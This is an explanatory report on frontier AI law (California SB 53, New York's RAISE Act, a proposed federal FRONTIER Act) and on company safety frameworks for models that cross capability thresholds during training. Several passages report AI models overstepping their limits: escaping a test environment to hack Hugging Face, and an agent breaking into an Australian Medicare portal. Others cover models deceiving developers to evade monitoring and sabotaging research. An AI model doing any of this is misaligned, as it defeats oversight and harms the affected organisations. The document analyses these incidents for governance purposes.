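Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model with more than 10^26 operations. Computation that the developer intends to use counts towards this total, so a developer qualifies by starting a large enough run. RL and other later training also count. Most of the stricter duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

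California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP from the earlier sections would therefore fall outside the California law, even if it produced a model with a dangerous ability. A 100-day run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cross the threshold on day 28.

The law is less clear about when it covers a model than about when it covers a developer. Several duties concern "frontier models", which the law defines as models already trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans a 100-day run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the law covers the developer from day 1, but the model will not pass the threshold until day 67. On a literal reading, the developer would not have to report a serious incident on day 60, because the model would not yet be a frontier model.

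A court might well reject that reading, because the law directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes and requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights". But California could easily remove the doubt by extending the definition to models that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

### What developers must report in California

A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve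 the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

These summaries could reveal a dangerous checkpoint before release, but the law does not define "internal use". Using a checkpoint to write the company's code clearly counts. A developer could argue that training and testing do not, although OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

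All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

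If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the last kind of incident can occur without anyone being harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a half-trained model, this law would require the developer to report it only if someone was hurt. A test showing that the model has crossed a capability threshold is not on the list. This fits poorly with the legislature's finding that incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge".

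Employees can fill part of this gap. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report to California's attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to wait for an incident. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and normally share those reports with directors every quarter. An employee who saw managers ignore an alarming test result could therefore alert the government the same day, but the law does not require it.

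### Companies must follow their own rules

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and applies safeguards. If the developer has promised to pause training after a model crosses a threshold, breaking that promise can violate state law.

This makes voluntary commitments more meaningful, but it has limits. The law requires companies to describe how they review risks and safeguards for decisions about release and extensive internal use, but it doesn't mention the decision to continue training. A company can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. If a company got an alarming test result and dropped its promise to pause that same day, the public might not learn of the change for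 a month.

Finally, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. At that rate, a run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $250 million. The maximum fine for one violation would be 0.4% of that, so a company might find it cheaper to break its promise than to leave the chips idle.

An early dispute about compliance concerned a release. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. Outsiders could check for these documents because the models were public, but they would have had much more trouble noticing a broken promise about a training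 checkpoint.

### New York's version

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines developers, models and incidents as California does, so starting a large enough training run again makes a company a developer under the law, and crossing a threshold is again not an incident. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

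New York's Act improves on California's mainly by requiring faster incident reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second condition stops a company from delaying the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York's new office for the Act, within the Department of Financial Services, must also agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months, while California lets the developer choose the schedule.

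New York will also forbid large developers to develop a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and lasts for up to two years. Developers need not describe a particular training run or the abilities they expect from it. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, while other violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

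A more promising provision lets the office write further rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use it to require prompt notice when a model crosses a threshold, without new legislation.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

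### The test of the Hugging Face breach

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and that Wiener called the narrower law a mistake. The law's definitions soon proved too narrow, apparently because most of them require physical harm or enormous damage and the breach caused neither.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

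California has used its general powers in the meantime. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served OpenAI with a subpoena for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball's 2 October report, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Such a case can cover a company's conduct during development, but it doesn't set a deadline for developers to report future surprising test results.

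### What the federal government did in 2026

IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York completed its law after this order was issued. California's SB 53 applies except where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

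US federal oversight of AI development has relied heavily on companies' cooperation. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. Duball reports that by October 2026 companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

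The government acted much more forcefully against Anthropic on 12 June, when it ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew both models to comply.

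Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The export controls directive reportedly covered access to two released models, not training. A similar order about an unfinished model could still interrupt a training run, because it would bar foreign engineers from working on the checkpoints. The directive shows that the government can act within days when it believes a model is dangerous, but the government had no standing rule for learning about the models while they were in training. Egan, a former government legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented"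 in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so developers can't treat them as a settled procedure.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require incident reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the act, stolen weights and loss of control would no longer have to cause death or injury to be reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

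The bill's list of incidents still does not include crossing a threshold. But the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would examine risks from internal use and report at least every six months. These assessors could learn of a crossing from the company's records, even if the company had no duty to announce it.

### South Korea's duty across the life cycle

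South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also has a computation threshold. Companies with systems above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life cycle, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties could cover a long RL stage after a model passes the threshold. But the threshold counts computation already used in training, so the Act is less clearly useful before a model reaches it than the EU's rule, which applies to planned runs.

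### A surprise on day 60

Suppose a large developer starts the 100-day run of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 April 2027, when both state laws will be in force. On 30 May, day 60, a test shows that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. This puts it above the company's own threshold. The model has harmed nobody and has not deceived its developer.

The developer does not have to file an incident report in California or New York. If its staff are using the model internally and it has assessed the resulting risk, it must include the assessment in its next summary. If summaries are due every three months and the previous one was on 29 May, the next is due on 29 August, 91 days after the test and 51 days after training ends.

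If nobody uses the model internally, neither law clearly requires any disclosure until the public report at release. A release on 9 October would come 132 days after the test. The developer would have notified the EU before training because of the planned computation, and the test would not trigger another notice.

The abandoned federal rule would have been only slightly faster. The next quarterly notice would have been due on 15 July, six days after training ended. If the Commerce Department had sent its questions that day, the developer could have waited until 14 August to describe the test result.

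The deadlines are much shorter if the developer discovers an incident on day 60. The table shows the last date to report it under each law. It also shows the date that would apply under the FRONTIER Act if Congress had passed it and its reporting system were running.

| What the developer discovers on 30 May | California | New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability in a test | No incident report | No incident report | No incident report |
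| Stolen weights, with nobody hurt | No incident report | No incident report | 2 June |
| An escape and a minor hack, with nobody hurt and no deception of the developer | No incident report | No incident report | 2 June |
| Deception to evade monitoring that materially raises catastrophic risk | 14 June | 2 June | 2 June |
| A listed incident that puts lives at imminent risk | 31 May | 31 May | 31 May |

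The first row is the most important when a model crosses a threshold during training, because the developer can still prevent harm at that point. Reporting theft and escapes would be a clear improvement, but by then somebody already has the weights or the model has reached an outside system.

### What Australia's late notice reveals about deadlines

A breach in Australia shows how much time can pass before a reporting deadline begins. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

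| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
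| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told by about this date | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence in its review that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said the company had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

If a 72-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Either deadline would have shortened the delay after 12 August, but not the 54 days before it, when OpenAI had not yet documented the breach. If a model escaped on day 60 of the example run and the developer also took 54 days to notice, the developer would discover the escape on 23 July, two weeks after training had ended. A short deadline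 therefore helps little unless developers must also monitor their models during training and review the records promptly.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff didn't notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. California and New York each provide a dedicated channel for incident reports, but those reports go to state officials. If an incident doesn't threaten life, neither state's law requires the developer to notify a foreign government or the organisation its model attacked. Australia's government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027.

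## What have AI companies promised to do if a threshold is crossed during training?

The laws in the last two sections leave most decisions about an unfinished model to its developer, so the developer's safety policy often matters more. OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model reaches its Critical level before the company has defined adequate safeguards. Anthropic used to promise a pause whatever its rivals did, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only in certain competitive situations. Meta has promised to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk the company can't reduce. Amazon has promised to apply safeguards, but its policy sets no condition for stopping development.

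### Which companies promise to stop

METR compared twelve safety policies in December 2025 and recorded separately whether each company had set conditions for halting release and for halting development.

| Conditions in the policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| For halting release and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 |
| For halting release only | Amazon, xAI, Naver |
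| For halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

METR checked whether a policy contained any such condition, not how demanding it was. Its entry for Anthropic describes version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Even so, the table shows that a company can make a promise about release without making one about training. Amazon, xAI and Naver had named no point at which they must stop training a dangerous model.

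### Why OpenAI has two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, sets a High and a Critical level for three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, while one at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

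OpenAI's requirements for models at the High level apply mainly at release, because most of the harm at that level depends on outsiders using the model. In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help with making known weapons. The danger is that more people will attempt familiar kinds of attacks, and they can't use the model if OpenAI keeps it inside the company and protects the weights. The framework therefore requires strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release.

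At the Critical level, harm could occur without a release. A Critical model in biology could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones, so a single thief or rogue employee might be enough to cause harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets. In self-improvement, a model is Critical if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. New risks could then emerge inside the company faster than staff can find and control them.

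A model that OpenAI rates High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But only a Critical rating, in any of the three areas, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This is a stronger promise than most, but its wording leaves two gaps. First, OpenAI writes the standard itself and can end the halt once it has done so. It must still apply safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but it also decides what is sufficient. Second, the framework doesn't define "further development", so it's unclear whether a team would be complying if it stopped RL on the model but continued safety training or started work on its successor.

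OpenAI's framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level, and staff should begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross any threshold. The framework gives no minimum probability for either condition, so it is unclear whether they would apply to the earlier example of a run with a 27% chance of crossing.

An internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. It must try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results. In the framework, OpenAI promises to give the public information about major deployments, but does not promise to announce that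 a model has crossed a threshold in training. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, so it told the public much sooner than its framework required.

### An update that came too late

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, and that most of the document dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model under the existing text.

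OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the 2025 text remains the best guide to its promises. In September, OpenAI said it was also working on a framework to set out the safety documentation it wants before any frontier RL run continues. If it adopts the framework, the company will have to make a case for safety before each large run, instead of waiting for a test to show that a model is dangerous.

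OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond current law. Having two frameworks could weaken the promise to halt. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, as the previous section explained, but OpenAI could argue that this requirement covers only its Frontier Governance Framework.

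### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. According to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

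The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. This was stricter in one respect, because passing tests chosen in advance was no longer enough. But Anthropic also loosened some rules. If a model could copy itself and survive without help, Anthropic would do further testing and speed up its preparations, but would no longer automatically apply stronger safeguards.

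Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at this level didn't depend on theft.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. The table compares the commitments before February with those now in force.

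| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training without adequate safeguards | Ruled out, whatever rivals did | Delay promised only in two competitive situations |
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable | Carry out the company's plans and press for industry-wide safety |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Standards attached to each threshold | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
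| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept, with a promise to maintain or improve them |
| Safety goals | No public roadmap | Public roadmap, not a hard commitment |
| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months |

Anthropic's promise to stop is clearly weaker than before, although its reporting is now broader. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. It must also admit when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

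### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

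Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Given the unclear result, it sensibly published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although the policy would have required this only after a model crossed the threshold.

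In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still credits the company for abandoning the promise openly, which he considers much better than quietly breaking it later. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejects the idea that the earlier promise had always depended on rivals. The commenter argues that the old text clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, so moving to a conditional policy was a "massive" change.

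The critics are right about the size of the change. Anthropic's argument about rivals has some merit, because a pause by one company can reduce its influence without making the world safer. But this supports an exception when a less careful rival is close behind, not the removal of the general rule. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise to pause and required its board to approve any exception publicly.

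### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and further acceleration seems likely.

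| Anthropic's competitive position | Promise for a highly capable model |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
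| A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, though the policy doesn't state it. The situation it describes is probably the most common one in a close race, because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic accepts that it often won't know which situation applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

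The promise can apply when a crossing is only expected, because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Whether it applies also depends on the exact definition of the threshold, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July. Suppose effective compute normally rises ninefold each year. Twice that pace would be an 81-fold rise, or two ninefold steps in a year. But suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year for other reasons, and AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what would otherwise have happened, but under the July wording the model would not cross the threshold on this ground. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress isn't runaway. This is a fair point about acceleration, but a model that does so much of the research could still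 sabotage it.

Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't cover models that cross its other thresholds. If a model could substitute for scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of misuse and advise policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require the fourth of the research institute RAND's five security levels, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed.

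Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They must promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, of their decision. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

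The trust also receives regular briefings on model training and test results. This is the closest the policy comes to a duty to tell someone about an unfinished model, although the trust can't stop the training.

### Other companies and the surprise on day 60

METR quotes the rules in Google DeepMind's third framework, from 2025. The company sets capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", for misuse, AI research and misalignment. If test results reach a warning level, the company makes a response plan, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists several internal councils that may review and approve it.

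Meta's rule was to "stop development" if a model reached critical risk and Meta could not reduce that risk. Amazon said only that its development team would apply appropriate safeguards once tests showed that a model had crossed a critical threshold.

The previous section's example illustrates these differences. A test on day 60 shows that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Suppose it can do this across many well-protected systems.

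| Company | Does the model cross a threshold? | What happens to training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, Critical for cybersecurity | Halts until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4 has no separate cybersecurity threshold | No promise to stop |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the ability reaches its level for cyber misuse | Depends on the response plan, with conditions for a halt |
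| Meta | Yes, if the model uniquely enables one of its catastrophic attack scenarios | Stops if Meta can't reduce the critical risk |
| Amazon | Yes, if the ability reaches its level for offensive cyber operations | Can continue while Amazon applies safeguards and, if necessary, holds back release |

The Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon rows reflect the policies in METR's December 2025 comparison. The Anthropic row is surprising because METR listed cyber operations among the dangers covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. A model like this could still cross another of Anthropic's thresholds, for example if it also had wide access inside the company and could sabotage the company's work.

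### When a rival goes ahead

OpenAI keeps its safeguards by default, but it may lower them in a given area if another developer has built or released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share evidence that it has done so.

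When a company is uncertain about a rival, OpenAI's rule keeps the safeguards in place, whereas Anthropic's allows the company to continue. OpenAI's rule is much safer for a developer that has just discovered that its model has crossed a threshold, because nobody can confirm much about a rival's unreleased model in a few days. It also reduces the risk that two companies will each lower their safeguards because of a rumour about the other.

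Meta's exception was less visible because it lay in the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, once a rival's public model could enable the same attack, Meta's model would no longer be unique, and the threshold would stop applying without any announcement. Several other developers avoid this problem by comparing a model with a fixed baseline, so that each new model doesn't make the next one look harmless. OpenAI's High level in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and one of Google DeepMind's thresholds compares it with a world without generative AI.

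In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he now wants developers to slow down, and proposes legislation to set the pace for all of them. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models the day Amodei's essay was published. A company can do more than its policy promises, but nobody can hold it to those extra steps in advance.

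### What the Seoul commitments added

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to define thresholds at which risks become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

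This statement was unusually clear that unfinished models matter, and it contained no exception for competition. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the words "as appropriate" let it decide whether to assess a model during training.

The companies were to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025). By December 2025, METR had found policies from only twelve of the twenty signatories. Nine of these policies covered when to test, and eight, from just 40% of the signatories, included the most important promise, conditions for halting development.

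Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, because under it the company may continue with a highly capable model whose risks it hasn't contained if a careless rival is close. Anthropic could reply that the industry-wide recommendations aren't the thresholds it adopted under the Seoul commitments, but in that case the commitments do little to restrict a company that defines its own limits.

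Pistillo notes that seventeen Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments in late 2024. They promised to manage risks throughout development and deployment and to define realistic safety baselines.

### Can anyone tell when a promise applies?

According to Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, academic critics say the rules in these policies are too vague, too narrow and too hard to verify. He says reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The 2025 version specifies the baseline for comparison, but the High rating still depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, so two teams with the same test results could disagree about whether a model is High.

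The British government has suggested a better standard, under which observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A threshold such as "completes at least 50 of these 100 tasks" would meet it. But a poor set-up can lower a score by nearly half (see the section on testing), so observers could agree on the score and still underestimate the danger. Clear thresholds are most useful for forcing a decision, which then requires a wider judgement.

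Pistillo proposes that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Every company could then test for the same early signs, and outsiders could compare companies. Testing for simpler skills would also give warnings earlier in a training run. The proposal works less well if a model acquires a dangerous ability through skills that nobody has listed. Pistillo also wants companies to make safety cases at set milestones during development.

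The companies' reliance on self-assessment is a bigger weakness than the vague wording of their promises. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who decide whether the evidence justifies a halt are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, although Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time. The trust also approves the choice of reviewers, who may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic asks reviewers to finish within 30 days of receiving a report, and a training run can change the model a great deal in that time. A separate yearly review mainly checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. OpenAI promises outside testing when it considers testing warranted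 and feasible.

### Should companies be free to change the rules?

A developer that gets an alarming result during training could in principle rewrite its rules before acting on the result. Anthropic can amend its policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust, and may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. It revised version 3.0 of the policy four times in 134 days. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls its rules a "living document".

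The case for letting companies change their rules is nevertheless strong, because they wrote some of their 2023 rules badly. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself, but the company later decided that models at that level of ability didn't need them. Its early testing interval also encouraged rushed work. OpenAI wrote its first framework when GPT-4 was its latest model, and Pistillo points out that later models showed an ability to scheme against their developers, which the framework didn't cover.

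These examples justify changing tests and thresholds as evidence improves. They give much less support for weakening what companies promise to do after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because being the only company to keep such a promise might be costly and do little good, not because pausing had proved technically mistaken.

Companies could keep most of the flexibility and still make firmer promises. They could cover a new danger or tighten a threshold at once, but apply any weaker rule only to training runs that start after they publish it. The developer in the example could still correct a badly designed test on day 61, if it explained the error, but its promise to stop would remain in force until the run ended.

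## What happened when companies paused or delayed training in 2026?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, in August and September, and Anthropic postponed the start of one large training run. Only the August pause had much to do with a capability threshold, and a security breach in July had already stopped some of OpenAI's work. The September pause followed another escape. Anthropic said in November that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but when it announced its delay 20 days later, it gave other reasons.

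### What the July breach had already stopped

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

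The stop had to be broad because OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run or test that involved tools. Before the breach, it had concentrated on the models its own staff were using and on frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs. The models in its research clusters had also been running with weaker protection than the models it sold. When OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively, it concluded that the ones on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

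OpenAI was already slowing down before it said anything about Astra, its next major model. Members of its technical staff said at the Black Hat cybersecurity conference in the first week of August that the company was testing more slowly while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Astra from 7 August to 3 September

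Astra was not involved in the July breach. OpenAI tested it over a few days in early August and found large improvements in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days since the announcement |
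|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding and paused Astra work that lacked new security controls | 0 |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in RL, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run | 21 |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | 25 |
| 3 September | Released Astra | 27 |

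On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. The company also began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.

Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a general stop also interrupts the research a company needs before it can safely resume.

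OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating, partly because the first results were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but staff worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on both. These expert tests are the strongest evidence for the rating, because OpenAI defines the Critical level by what a model can do against well-protected systems.

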